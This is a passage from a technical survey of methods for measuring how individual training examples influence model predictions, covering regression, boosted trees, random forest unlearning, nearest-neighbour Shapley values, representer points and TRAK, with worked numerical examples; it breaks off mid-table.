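Sorting easily maximises a sum but not a ratio, so their algorithm turns the ratio problem into a series of sorts. It starts with a guess η for the largest achievable drop, gives each point the score xᵢeᵢ + ηxᵢ², takes the top k, and replaces η with the drop that this group produces. It repeats these steps until the group stops changing, and that final group is the best one. Each round takes time proportional to n, and a few rounds are usually enough.

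The five points (10, 10), (10, 10), (1, 5), (1, 5) and (2, −6) give a slope of 0.961, and the algorithm looks for the pair whose removal lowers it most. With η = 0, each point at x = 10 scores 3.88 and each point at (1, 5) scores 4.04. The algorithm therefore picks the two points at (1, 5), but removing them lowers the slope by only 0.04. With η = 0.04, the scores become 7.84 and 4.08, so the algorithm switches to the pair at x = 10. Removing that pair lowers the slope by 1.29, and the next round picks the same pair.

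In a regression with several inputs, the method first uses the other inputs to predict the outcome and the input of interest, subtracts those predictions, and holds the results fixed during the search. The group it finds is the best for those fixed values, whereas a full refit would redo the subtraction without the deleted points. The subtracted predictions are estimates, and Konrad and Kuschnig give conditions under which, in large samples, the largest effect found comes close to what a first-order calculation would give with the true predictions. The algorithm removes the combinatorial search from a question that economists and medical researchers often ask, whether a handful of observations drives one coefficient, but it does not cover arbitrary queries or models.

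The most influential of many possible groups will look extreme even in a clean sample, so a large influence isn't automatically a sign of bad data. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) work out how large the maximum influence should be by chance. For groups of fixed size, the maximum follows a heavy-tailed distribution if the inputs or residuals are heavy-tailed, so very large values are unsurprising. If neither is heavy-tailed, or if the group grows slowly with the sample, extreme values are much rarer. To test a suspect group, they set it aside, split the remaining data into blocks, find the largest influence in each block, and fit the appropriate distribution to those maxima. The test gives the probability that ordinary sampling would produce a maximum as large as the one observed.

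## Influence in decision trees and boosted ensembles

When a training point is removed from a linear regression, a formula gives the exact change in the parameters. Decision trees are harder to analyse because training them also involves discrete choices, which either stay the same or change abruptly.

A regression tree predicts a number by applying yes-or-no tests to the inputs, such as whether x is below 2.5. Each test is a split, and each path of answers ends in a leaf. All examples that reach a leaf get the same prediction, the leaf value. If the tree is trained to minimize squared error, this value is the mean outcome of the training examples in that leaf. To choose each split, the training program tries many tests and keeps the one that leaves the smallest total squared error.

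### The fixed-structure assumption

Updating a leaf's mean after deleting one example takes a couple of operations, but searching for the best splits again takes much more work. Most influence methods for trees therefore assume that removing training examples changes a tree's leaf values but not its splits (the fixed-structure assumption).

The assumption can fail even in a tree with one split. Suppose the training points have x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and y = 0, 4, 6, 10. Splitting between x = 2 and x = 3 gives leaf values of 2 and 8 and a total squared error of 16. Either of the other two splits gives an error of 18.7, so the tree splits between x = 2 and x = 3 and predicts 2 for a query at x = 2.

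If we now delete the last point, (4, 10), the prediction stays at 2 under the fixed-structure assumption, because that point is not in the query's leaf. But when the program retrains on the other three points, the old split leaves an error of 8, while a split between 1 and 2 leaves only 2. The split therefore moves, the query joins the points with outcomes 4 and 6, and its prediction becomes 5. If the query's true value is 2, the deleted point's influence is 9 − 0 = 9, but the fixed-structure estimate is 0.

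Splits are more stable in larger datasets. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (Lin, Chung and colleagues, 2025) calls the best split robust to deleting a fraction δ of the data if its gain (the amount by which it reduces the error) is more than 1/(1 − δ) times that of any other split. In the example, δ is 1/4, so the required ratio is 1.33, but the two largest gains are 36 and 33.3, a ratio of 1.08. When one point is deleted from 10,000, a margin of 0.01% is enough. However, the condition assumes that the deleted points contribute no more than their share of the gain, so deleting an outlier can move a split that satisfies it.

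Splits near the bottom of a tree are less stable because each may depend on only about 20 examples, so deleting one removes about 5% of the data at that split. An ensemble of 200 trees with 31 leaves each has 6,000 splits, so a deletion has many chances to change at least one of them.

Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018) tested the fixed-structure assumption on census data in *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*. They sampled 2,000 training examples whose removal changed some tree's splits and 2,000 whose removal did not. For each group, they compared fixed-structure influence rankings with rankings from retraining, using a score that equals 1 when the top 100 match exactly. The score was 1.00 for examples that left the splits alone and 0.10 for examples that changed them, so the estimates for single deletions were reliable only when the assumption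 held.

### Gradient boosting

A single tree rarely predicts very well, so practitioners usually combine many. Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors that remain after the previous ones. It starts from a constant prediction, usually the mean outcome. For each training example, the program then computes g and h, the first and second derivatives of the example's loss with respect to its current prediction. It grows a tree and gives each leaf the value

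θ = −(sum of g in the leaf) / (sum of h in the leaf + λ),

where λ is a regularisation constant. For squared error with λ = 0, this is the mean residual in the leaf. The program multiplies the leaf values by a learning rate η, adds them to the predictions, and moves on to the next tree.

With the same four points, a starting value of 5 and η = 0.5, the first tree splits between 2 and 3. Its leaf values are −3 and 3, so the predictions become 3.5, 3.5, 6.5 and 6.5. The residuals are now −3.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 3.5. The second tree could split equally well between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4. If it splits between 1 and 2, the right-hand leaf holds three points with a mean residual of 1.167, and the prediction for the query at x = 2 becomes 3.5 + 0.583 = 4.083.

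### Refitting the leaves

Sharchilev and colleagues call their most direct method LeafRefit. To find the effect of removing example i, it goes through the trees in order and does the following for each:

1. Take example i out of its leaf.
2. Recompute the leaf values from the remaining examples.
3. Update the current predictions of all training examples, and recompute their derivatives for the next tree.

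Step 3 is necessary because one deletion affects later trees through other examples. Removing (4, 10) from the boosted example, with the starting value held at 5, leaves only (3, 6) in the first tree's right-hand leaf, so the leaf's value falls from 3 to 1. The prediction for (3, 6) drops from 6.5 to 5.5, and its residual changes from −0.5 to 0.5. That point shares a leaf with the query in the second tree, where the leaf value becomes 0.5 and the query's prediction becomes 3.75. If the program had removed (4, 10) but left the other residuals unchanged, the query's prediction would have been 3.5. In a larger ensemble, the changes spread to more examples with each tree, and a single deletion can eventually alter almost every prediction.

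LeafInfluence, also from Sharchilev and colleagues, is a version of influence functions for boosted trees. Instead of deleting example i, it considers a small change in the example's weight and computes the derivative of every leaf value with respect to that weight. Barring exact ties like the one above, a small enough change leaves every split in place, so this derivative needs no fixed-structure assumption. But it may approximate the effect of deletion poorly, because deletion is a large change in weight. The derivatives must also account for how changes in each tree affect later trees.

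This cascade accounts for most of the computation in both methods. Sharchilev and colleagues reduced it by following only the leaves where the most change had accumulated. For examples that did not change the splits, the agreement score with retraining was 0.38 when they followed no leaves, 0.87 when they followed 8 of the 64 leaves in each tree, and 0.96 when they followed 22. LeafInfSP, a single-point version of LeafInfluence, tracks only the changes to example i's own predictions.

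### BoostIn

Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, introduced BoostIn, which adapts TracIn, a method that adds up the effects of training steps in neural networks. In boosting, each tree is one step. BoostIn estimates how example i changed the value of its own leaf in each tree, and counts that change only if the query is in the same leaf:

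influence(i, q) ≈ Σₜ ℓ′ₜ(q) × η × (gᵢ + hᵢθ) / (H + λ).

The sum runs over the trees in which i and q share a leaf. In each term, ℓ′ₜ(q) is the slope of the query's loss with respect to its prediction after tree t, θ is the value of the shared leaf before multiplication by η, and H is the sum of h over that leaf. The derivatives gᵢ and hᵢ for example i are taken just before tree t.

In the example, the point (4, 10) shares a leaf with the query only in the second tree. There, gᵢ is 2(6.5 − 10) = −7, hᵢ is 2, θ is 1.167 and H is 6, so the fraction is −0.778, and multiplying it by η gives −0.389. Multiplying that by the slope of the query's loss, 2(4.083 − 2) = 4.167, gives an influence of about −1.62. The influence is negative because including the point raises the prediction, moving it further from the true value of 2.

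| Method | Estimated change in the query's prediction after deleting (4, 10) | Order of work to score all n examples with T trees |
|---|---|---|
| LeafRefit | −0.333 | Tn² |
| LeafInfluence | −0.222 | Tn³ |
| LeafInfSP | −0.306 | Tn |
| BoostIn | −0.389 | Tn |
| Retraining, starting value fixed | +0.042 | n trainings |

All four estimates have the wrong sign because both trees choose different splits after retraining. Four points are an extreme case, but on real data too, the estimates agree much more closely with each other than with the true values.

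The Tn³ figure for LeafInfluence comes from Brophy and colleagues, while Sharchilev and colleagues give Tn². Their published algorithm updates an entire n-by-n matrix at every tree, so running it separately for each training example takes Tn³ operations. Updating only each example's own row would reduce the total to Tn². With 10,000 examples (n) and 100 trees (T), Tn is a million, Tn² is ten billion and Tn³ is a hundred trillion.

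LeafRefit and LeafInfluence do most of their work upfront, computing and storing a separate set of leaf values or derivatives for each of the n training examples. Each query then has to pass through all n sets. BoostIn needs little preparation and uses the one existing ensemble, so each query takes about Tn operations.

### Tree kernels

A tree kernel measures how similarly an ensemble treats two examples. Brophy and colleagues use one that counts the trees in which the two examples share a leaf, giving more weight to small leaves. Their method, TREX, adapts representer points from neural networks. It trains a surrogate model on these similarities to imitate the boosted ensemble. The surrogate's prediction is a sum with one term per training example, and TREX measures an example's influence by subtracting its term and recording the change in the query's loss.

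TreeSim uses the similarity itself as the score, without a surrogate. The score has a plus sign if the training example and the query have the same label and a minus sign otherwise. In regression, two outcomes count as the same label if they lie on the same side of the query's prediction. TreeSim does not account for how well the ensemble fitted the training example, so comparing it with TREX shows how much similarity alone explains.

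### The comparison on 22 datasets

Brophy and colleagues compared eight methods, including leave-one-out retraining, on 22 tabular datasets, using LightGBM, XGBoost, CatBoost and scikit-learn. LeafRefit and LeafInfluence were too slow for the larger datasets, so the comparisons that include them cover 13 smaller ones. In each of five tests, they ranked the training examples by influence, then either changed the highest-ranked examples and retrained, or used the ranking to look for bad labels.

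| Test | What the researchers did | Leading methods |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, one query | Deleted the top 0.1% to 2% | LeafRefit, then BoostIn and LeafInfluence |
| Relabelling, one query | Gave the top 0.1% to 2% a chosen label | LeafRefit, then LeafInfluence, TREX and TreeSim |
| Removal, many queries | Deleted the top 5% to 50% | BoostIn and LeafInfSP |
| Label noise, many queries | Randomly changed the labels of the top 5% to 50% | BoostIn |
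| Finding wrong labels | Corrupted 40% of labels, then inspected the most harmful 5% to 30% | BoostIn and LeafInfSP |

Deleting the examples that BoostIn rated as influential for many queries raised the loss on separate test data 2.2 times as much as deleting random examples did. Deleting those chosen by LeafInfSP raised it 1.7 times as much. For finding wrong labels, the leading methods ranked only slightly above the much simpler procedure of inspecting the training examples with the highest loss first. An analyst who only wants to clean labels may therefore not need influence scores.

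BoostIn was more than four orders of magnitude faster than LeafInfluence. LeafRefit and LeafInfluence are meant to avoid retraining, but they took longer to set up than leave-one-out retraining. This seems to contradict a survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd, who also co-wrote the 22-dataset study. The survey describes LeafRefit as an efficient estimator of leave-one-out influence because it skips the search for splits. But LeafRefit still recomputes derivatives for the training examples at every tree, and retraining uses the boosting libraries' highly optimised code. Sharchilev and colleagues had reported that their methods ran much faster than retraining, so the relative speed depends partly on the implementation. BoostIn and LeafInfSP take little compute, but some other methods that keep the splits fixed do not.

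### Why exact single deletions chose poor groups

Leave-one-out retraining did only slightly better than random when the researchers removed the top-ranked examples for one query. To find out why, they repeated the test, removing examples one at a time. Removing leave-one-out's top-ranked example raised the query's loss more than removing any other method's top-ranked example, as it should by definition. But removing its top two examples had less effect, on average, than removing the top one alone.

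The one-split tree shows how this can happen. The query is again at x = 2 with a true value of 2.

| Deleted point | Influence from retraining | Fixed-structure estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 9 | 4 |
| (2, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 6) | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 10) | 9 | 0 |

(After deleting (2, 4), the new split falls exactly at x = 2, and the usual convention sends the query left.)

Leave-one-out ranks (1, 0) and (4, 10) highest. Deleting either moves the split and raises the query's prediction to 5. Deleting both leaves the split in its original place between 2 and 3 and gives a prediction of 4, so the group influence is only 4, less than that of either point alone. The fixed-structure estimates instead rank the two points in the query's leaf, (1, 0) and (2, 4), highest. Deleting both of these raises the prediction to 6, for a group influence of 16, the largest of any pair.

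Whether removing an example changes the splits often depends on exactly which other examples are present, so such a change is a poor guide to what happens when more examples are removed. Sharing a leaf with the query is more stable. If many of the query's leaf-mates are removed, its prediction will probably move whatever happens to the splits. Brophy and colleagues offer a similar explanation and support it with two observations. Removing the single example that leave-one-out ranked highest visibly changed which training examples shared leaves with the query. Leave-one-out scores also correlated weakly with those of every other method, including LeafInfluence, which is supposed to approximate them.

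Recalculating the scores after each removal helped every method except random selection, as it did in linear models. Leave-one-out still levelled off, and LeafRefit and BoostIn overtook it. LeafRefit differs from leave-one-out only in keeping the splits fixed. This fixed-structure assumption makes estimates of single deletions less accurate, but in these tests it improved the choice of groups to remove.

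### Exact deletion in random forests

A random forest averages independently trained trees, so changing one tree doesn't affect the others. Brophy and Lowd (2020), in *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests*, used this to delete examples exactly, including any changes to the splits. In their DaRE forests, each split stores counts of the labels on either side of several candidate thresholds. To delete an example, the program follows its path down each tree, updating the counts and checking whether each split is still the best. If a split no longer is, the program retrains only the part of the tree from that point down.

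Two design choices make retraining rarer. Each split considers only a random sample of thresholds, often between 5 and 25 per input. In some versions, the program also randomly chooses the few splits at the top of each tree, so they hardly depend on the data. Retraining at those splits would take the most computation because they involve the most examples.

In Brophy and Lowd's tests on 14 datasets, deleting randomly chosen examples was on average 257 times as fast as retraining. Choosing the top splits at random made deletion up to 1,272 times as fast as retraining, with a small loss of accuracy. Without random splits, the average speed-up fell to 52 times when each deletion removed the most disruptive of 1,000 candidates. Deletion takes as long as retraining if the split at the top of every tree changes.

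On a physics dataset with 11 million examples, retraining took 1.3 hours and a deletion took 0.283 seconds on average. At those speeds, computing leave-one-out influence for 10 million examples would take about 33 days by deletion or nearly 1,500 years by retraining. Brophy and Lowd suggest that fast deletion could make leave-one-out viable for forests. However, their forests store extra counts and, including the training data, needed 6 to 26 times as much memory as ordinary ones.

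The result is exact only for a forest built this way from the start. An updated forest has the same probability distribution as a retrained one, but when part of a tree is rebuilt with new random choices, some of the change in a prediction may come from those choices rather than from the missing example.

*DynFrs* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) speeds up deletion by using each example in only a fraction q of the trees. With q = 0.1, a deletion affects a tenth of the trees, and each of those contains a tenth of the data, so even plain retraining of the affected trees is 100 times faster. If a deletion changes a split, the program marks the split and postpones rebuilding until a later query reaches it, then rebuilds only the path that query follows. This suits influence analysis because one query uses only one path per tree. Wang and colleagues report speed-ups of 4,000 to 1,500,000 times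 over retraining the whole forest.

Boosted ensembles are harder to update, because a change in one tree alters the errors that all later trees fit. Lin and colleagues check each split after a deletion and retrain the part of the tree below any split that is no longer the best. To save time, they reuse outdated derivatives and keep some splits that are no longer the best, so the result only approximates full retraining.

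*FUTURE* (2025) removes data from tree ensembles without measuring influence. It converts the ensemble into a form that gradients can adjust, then pushes its predictions on the deleted examples towards equal probability for every label. This target differs from that of leave-one-out retraining, because a model that never saw an example may still predict its label confidently after seeing similar ones.

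### Predictions as weighted sums of training labels

Besides the effect of deleting an example, one can compute exactly how much each training outcome contributes to a tree's prediction. With the splits fixed, a regression tree's prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. Each of the m examples in the query's leaf has weight 1/m, and all others have weight 0. A forest averages these weights over its trees. *AXIL* (Geertsema and Lu, 2023) shows that the same kind of formula holds for boosting with squared error, because averaging residuals, multiplying by the learning rate and adding trees are all linear operations.

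For the two-tree ensemble above, the query's prediction at x = 2 is

0.271 × 0 + 0.4375 × 4 + 0.146 × 6 + 0.146 × 10 = 4.083.

Raising the outcome of the last training point from 10 to 11 would therefore raise the prediction by 0.146, provided the splits stay the same. This increase includes the point's effect on the starting mean. In linear regression, the corresponding weight of a point's outcome on its own fitted value is called its leverage.

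A table of the weights between all pairs of a million training examples would fill 8 terabytes, so Geertsema and Lu's method computes only the row for one query. It works from the last tree to the first, averaging a list of n numbers within the leaves of each tree, so the total computation is of order Tn. It stores only the leaf that each training example reached in each tree. With 100 trees, computing exact weights for ten queries took 12 seconds for a million training examples and 121 seconds for ten million.

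AXIL's weights are exact for changes in labels but not for deletions, so Geertsema and Lu also tested them by retraining. On 20 regression datasets, they removed the examples with the largest absolute scores for a query, up to 2% of the data, and measured how much the prediction changed after retraining. AXIL produced the largest average change on 14 datasets. It was not significantly worse than the best method on 18, compared with 11 for BoostIn, 9 for TREX and 1 for LeafInfluence. The test favors AXIL somewhat, because it measures changes in the prediction, while the other methods estimate changes in the loss. Still, AXIL did as well as methods designed for deletion, even though it ignores both deletion and changes in splits.

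This tractability doesn't make a boosted ensemble interpretable. Some of the LightGBM models in the 22-dataset study had 200 trees with up to 91 leaves each, and nobody can follow how as many as 18,200 leaf values combine into a prediction. The weights can show which training labels a prediction depends on, but not why the splits grouped those examples.

AXIL's exact formula works only when the prediction is linear in the labels. Classification forests qualify, because each leaf predicts the share of its training examples in each class. Boosted classifiers usually don't, because they start from the log-odds and adjust it using a non-quadratic loss. Boosting with absolute error doesn't qualify either, because each tree fits only the signs of the residuals. Geertsema and Lu also prove that no fixed set of weights on the training labels can describe a broad class of neural networks, because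 changing a label changes the hidden layers as well as the final sum.

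## Nearest neighbours, last layers and linearised networks as stand-ins

No deletion formula exists for a deep network. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite a proof that finding one example's exact effect on a multilayer network can be NP-complete in the worst case. One alternative is to compute influence in a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network.

A network that classifies images or text first turns each input into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer combines the features into a score for each class. Most surrogates keep the features and apply a tractable model to them, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier or a linear layer. Another surrogate approximates the whole network by a model that is linear in all its parameters.

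All these methods rely on an example's influence in the surrogate matching its influence in the network. The two can differ because the surrogate uses the features differently from the network, or because the features were learned from the training data. Removing examples might change the features, but a surrogate built on them holds them fixed, much as most influence methods for trees hold the splits fixed.

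### The Shapley value of a training example

Most work on nearest-neighbour surrogates computes Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. In *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) wanted to use them to divide a payment among patients who had contributed medical records to a training set.

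Let v(S) be the performance of a model trained on a subset S of the data, for instance its accuracy on a query. Put the n training examples in a random order and add them one at a time, retraining after each. The change in v when example i arrives is its marginal contribution, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. Equivalently,

s(i) = (1/n) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

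where the sum runs over every subset S that lacks i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such subsets of the same size. Leave-one-out influence uses only one of these subsets, the one that contains all the other examples. Two identical copies of a useful example can therefore both have a leave-one-out influence of zero, while their Shapley values share the credit equally.

The Shapley value is the only measure with all four of these properties. The values add up to the performance of the full model (minus that of a model with no data). Examples that always contribute the same amount get the same value. An example that never contributes gets zero. If two performance measures are added together, each example's value is the sum of its values under the two measures, so an analyst can score each query separately and average the results. These properties make the measure attractive for dividing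 money, but they don't make it a prediction of the effect of deleting an example.

An exact calculation from the definition requires training a model on every subset, which means about 10³⁰ trainings for 100 examples. Sampling estimators instead use a limited number of random orders. Jia and colleagues use a bound that applies when performance is between 0 and 1. It guarantees that all n errors are below ε with probability 1 − δ after (2/ε²) × ln(2n/δ) orders. With 1,000 examples and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 2,000 orders, or two million trainings. An error of 0.1 is still large, because 1,000 values that sum to at most 1 have an average of at most 0.001. The bound covers the worst case, and real data may need fewer orders.

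Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced two shortcuts. One stops adding examples from an ordering once further examples barely change the model's performance. The other takes a single gradient step on each new example instead of retraining. *Scalability vs. Utility* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) found that these estimators could handle about a thousand examples with simple models in reasonable time, but not larger datasets or deep networks.

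### Exact values for nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier needs no training. It finds the k training examples whose features are closest to the query's and gives each label a probability equal to its share of those neighbours. For a subset S of the training examples, Jia and colleagues define v(S) as the number of the query's k nearest neighbours in S that share its true label, divided by k. They found that, with this definition, sorting the examples by distance is enough to calculate every Shapley value exactly.

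Number the examples from 1, the nearest, to n, the farthest. Let cᵢ be 1 if example i has the query's correct label and 0 otherwise. Then, for k no larger than n,

sₙ = cₙ / n

sᵢ = sᵢ₊₁ + (cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁)/k × min(k, i)/i.

The recursion works because examples i and i + 1 are adjacent in the ranking, so every other example is either nearer than both or farther than both. Replacing example i + 1 with example i in a subset changes the performance by (cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁)/k if the subset contains fewer than k nearer examples, and has no effect otherwise. When examples are added in a random order, the number of nearer examples already added is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to i − 1, so it is below k with probability min(k, i)/i.

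Take k = 1 and three examples whose labels are right, wrong and right, from nearest to farthest. The farthest has value 1/3. The middle one has 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest has −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. Listing all six orders gives the same answer:

| Order of arrival | Nearest (right) | Middle (wrong) | Farthest (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest, middle, farthest | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest, farthest, middle | +1 | 0 | 0 |
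| Middle, nearest, farthest | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle, farthest, nearest | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Farthest, nearest, middle | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Farthest, middle, nearest | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | 5/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 |

The values sum to 1, which is the full classifier's performance. The leave-one-out scores under the same v are 1, 0 and 0, so they don't distinguish the example with the wrong label from the redundant one with the right label. Leave-one-out gives zero to every example outside the k nearest, however large the dataset.

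Each training example first passes through the network once to produce its features. Storing 2,048 features for each of a million images takes about 8 gigabytes. Each query then requires computing the distances to all n training examples and sorting them, which takes time proportional to n log n. In Jia and colleagues' tests, one query took 0.78 seconds with 60,000 images, 11 seconds with a million and 203 seconds with ten million. An approximate search for neighbours made this three to five times faster, with a tolerance of 0.1 on each value. At that tolerance, only the ten or so nearest examples get a score.

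The recursion requires all k neighbours to have equal weight. If nearer neighbours count for more, Jia and colleagues' exact algorithm takes about nᵏ operations. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) describes a 2024 algorithm whose running time grows only as n², for classifiers whose weights take a limited number of values.

Each example's score also depends on the rest of the data. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) points out that this creates a privacy risk, since a data owner who sees one score may learn something about other people's examples.

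### How well neighbours stand in for a network

Jia and colleagues suggest using a network's own features and choosing k so that the neighbours' predictions perform about as well as the network's. On features from deep networks, nearest-neighbour classifiers came fairly close to logistic regression in accuracy, with 80% to 83% against 87% on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. But two models can be equally accurate and still depend on different training examples. Jia and colleagues compared the surrogate's Shapley values directly with another model's only once, using logistic regression on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and the two sets of values were correlated. They also warn that the surrogate can't distinguish neighbouring examples with the same label. This follows from the recursion, which gives two neighbouring examples equal values when cᵢ equals cᵢ₊₁.

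Wu and colleagues compared the surrogate with methods that retrain the model under study. In one test, they trained logistic regression on 1,000 handwritten digits from one collection and tested it on digits from another. They then removed every training example with a zero or negative score and retrained it.

| Scores used to select the training data | Accuracy, MNIST to USPS | Accuracy, USPS to MNIST |
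|---|---|---|
| No selection | 31.7% | 23.4% |
| Nearest-neighbour Shapley | 47.0% | 29.8% |
| Sampled Shapley with retraining | 44.9% | 29.6% |
| Nearest-neighbour leave-one-out | 37.4% | 24.5% |
| Leave-one-out with retraining | 29.4% | 23.5% |

The surrogate also found wrong labels fastest when Wu and colleagues corrupted 10% of the labels in a set of clothing images. But the sampling estimators were slightly better at choosing a small representative subset of census data.

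This is good evidence that the scores help people choose data, but weaker evidence that they match influence in a particular network. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) reports that the method quickly became popular for choosing data. For images, Wu and colleagues took the features from MobileNet, which others had trained on a different dataset, so the scores would be the same whatever model was later trained on the digits. Wu and colleagues explain that the features have to come from other data if the scores are to be true Shapley values. Otherwise, every example has already helped to shape the features, and v(S) no longer describes a model trained only on S. An analyst therefore has to choose between features that reflect the network under study and scores that are true Shapley values.

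The choice of outside features mattered little in these tests. Five pretrained networks gave similar results, and the gap between Shapley and leave-one-out scores was much larger than the gaps between networks.

### Representer points

The last layer of a network is already a linear model of the features, so another option is to analyse that layer directly. Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues did this in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which splits a network's output into one term per training example.

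For a single output, let uᵢ be the features of example i and w the weights of the last layer, so that the output is w·uᵢ. Suppose that training chooses w to minimise the sum of the losses plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. At the minimum, the gradient is zero:

Σ gᵢuᵢ + 2λw = 0,

where gᵢ is the derivative of example i's loss with respect to its output. Solving for w and multiplying by the query's features gives

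w·u_q = Σ αᵢ(uᵢ·u_q), with αᵢ = −gᵢ/(2λ).

Each term is a representer value. It is large if the example's features resemble the query's and the example's loss is still sensitive to the network's output, as it is for examples the network fits poorly. With several classes, each class has its own α values.

Once the features and the α values are on disk, a query takes one dot product per training example. With 50,000 examples and 2,048 features, that is about 100 million multiplications, which a modern processor does in well under a second.

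The formula holds only if the last layer is trained with a penalty (λ > 0) and its gradient has reached zero. Ordinary training often meets neither condition, so the analyst usually has to fine-tune the last layer with a penalty until it converges. The decomposition is then exact for the fine-tuned layer, which may differ slightly from the original.

Representer values can also be misread, because they don't measure the effect of deleting a point. In the ridge regression on four points with λ = 1, the slope is 0.85 and the prediction at x = 4 is 3.4. The representer values of the points (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (5, 1.2) are 4.6, 18.4, 41.4 and −61.0, which sum to 3.4. But deleting the outlier (5, 1.2) and refitting raises the prediction by only 4.1, because the α values of the other three points change as well. Halving λ would roughly double all four representer values but barely change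 the prediction.

The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that representer points and influence functions found wrong labels equally well in the original experiments, and that the examples chosen by representer points affected performance more. According to the survey, the drawback of representer points is that they depend only on the last layer's inputs.

### What the last layer leaves out

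Suppose a network learned to detect stripes from a few hundred photographs. Retraining without them might remove the stripe feature, and with it the network's ability to recognise zebras. A last-layer method holds the feature fixed and adjusts only the weight on it.

Park and colleagues computed influence scores twice, once from the last layer alone and once from gradients in all layers, averaging over 100 trained networks each time. They compared the two using the linear datamodeling score, which tests how well influence scores predict the behaviour of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. Using all layers raised this score from 0.198 to 0.516 for telling cats from dogs, from 0.120 to 0.413 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and from 0.195 to 0.589 for QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question. The rest of the method was the same, so the earlier layers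 must contain much of the information about influence.

Yeh later came to a similar view of last-layer methods. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), which Yeh co-wrote, argues that scores from the last layer suffer from cancellation. Very different examples share the weights in that layer, so their gradients push the same weights in opposite directions and the weights barely move. An example can then have a large gradient and a large score but little net effect. The paper recommends using the first layer, where examples have less in common. According to a footnote, the claim is limited to networks trained as a whole to produce a single classification score, and may not hold for generative models or when training adjusts only the last layer.

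*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) disputes this explanation. It measures cancellation in several language models and concludes that cancellation doesn't reliably predict which layers will give good influence estimates. It also proves that adding weights with high cancellation can improve an estimate. Comparisons like Park and colleagues' are therefore better evidence for looking beyond the last layer than cancellation is.

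### Linearising the whole network

A linear surrogate can include every layer. Write f(z; θ) for the network's output on example z and θ* for the trained parameters. Near θ*, the output is approximately

f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*)·(θ − θ*),

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. This is a linear model in θ, and its inputs are the entries of the gradient instead of pixels or words.

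Suppose a network with two parameters, a and b, predicts abx. If training ends at a = 2 and b = 0.5, the network predicts x, and its gradient with respect to (a, b) is (0.5x, 2x). If retraining without some examples moved the parameters to 2.1 and 0.6, the retrained network would predict 1.26x and the linearised network would predict 1.25x. If retraining moved them to 4 and 1.5, the retrained network would predict 6x, but the linearised network would predict only 4x. The linearised network is therefore reliable when removing data changes the parameters a little, but less so when it changes them a lot.

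Theory offers some support for linearisation, since very wide networks behave much like their linearised versions during training. Experiments with ordinary networks have also often found the approximation reasonable. However, it is hard to compute because the linear model has as many inputs as the network has parameters.

### TRAK step by step

Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, makes the linearised network small enough to analyse. The name stands for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel. It works as follows:

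1. Take the log-odds of the correct class, ln(p/(1 − p)), as the output, and linearise it. The usual classification loss is then ln(1 + e⁻ᶠ), where f is this output. Fitting the linearised network is therefore a logistic regression on gradients, even if there are 1,000 classes.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to get a projected gradient with k entries. Park and colleagues mostly used values of k between 1,000 and 20,000. With high probability, random projection nearly preserves the dot products between gradients, and these are what determine the fit.
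3. Score each training example with a simplified version of the one-step formula for deleting a point from a logistic regression.
4. Repeat this for several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, and average.
5. If there are many classes, shrink all scores towards zero and set the smallest to exactly zero, since a query usually depends on few examples.

The formula in step 3 is

score(i, q) = φ_qᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ),

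where φᵢ and φ_q are the projected gradients of the training example and the query, Φ stacks the projected gradients of all n training examples, and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to example i's correct label. The matrix to invert has k² entries instead of p² for a network with p parameters. A positive score means that the example raises the log-odds of the query's correct class, which lowers its loss.

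The formula leaves out the Newton step's division by 1 − hᵢ, which corrects for leverage, and the weights πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) inside the matrix. Park and colleagues tested these omissions on the cat and dog images, where the simplified formula had a linear datamodeling score of 0.499. Restoring the leverage correction made no difference. A likely reason is that the correction was similar for most images, since 2,000 inputs and 10,000 images give an average leverage of 0.2. Restoring the weights alone lowered the score to 0.403, contrary to what the theory suggests. Removing the inverse matrix, which leaves little more than the similarity between gradients, lowered the score to 0.056. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) uses the same simplified formula.

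Larger projection sizes k preserve the dot products better, but beyond a certain size the scores got worse. Park and colleagues suspect that a small projection acts as regularisation. The best size grew with the number of networks averaged.

Averaging over seeds also matters a great deal. With one network, the score on cats and dogs was only 0.096. But an average over seeds is less suited to explaining the output of one deployed network.

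### Accuracy and cost against the alternatives

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with datamodels and with methods that use gradients from one or a few networks. Datamodels are linear predictors fitted to the results of retraining on thousands of random subsets of the training data. Each cell below gives the linear datamodeling score and the total computing time on one A100 graphics processor, including training the networks.

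| Task | TRAK | Datamodels | TracIn | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
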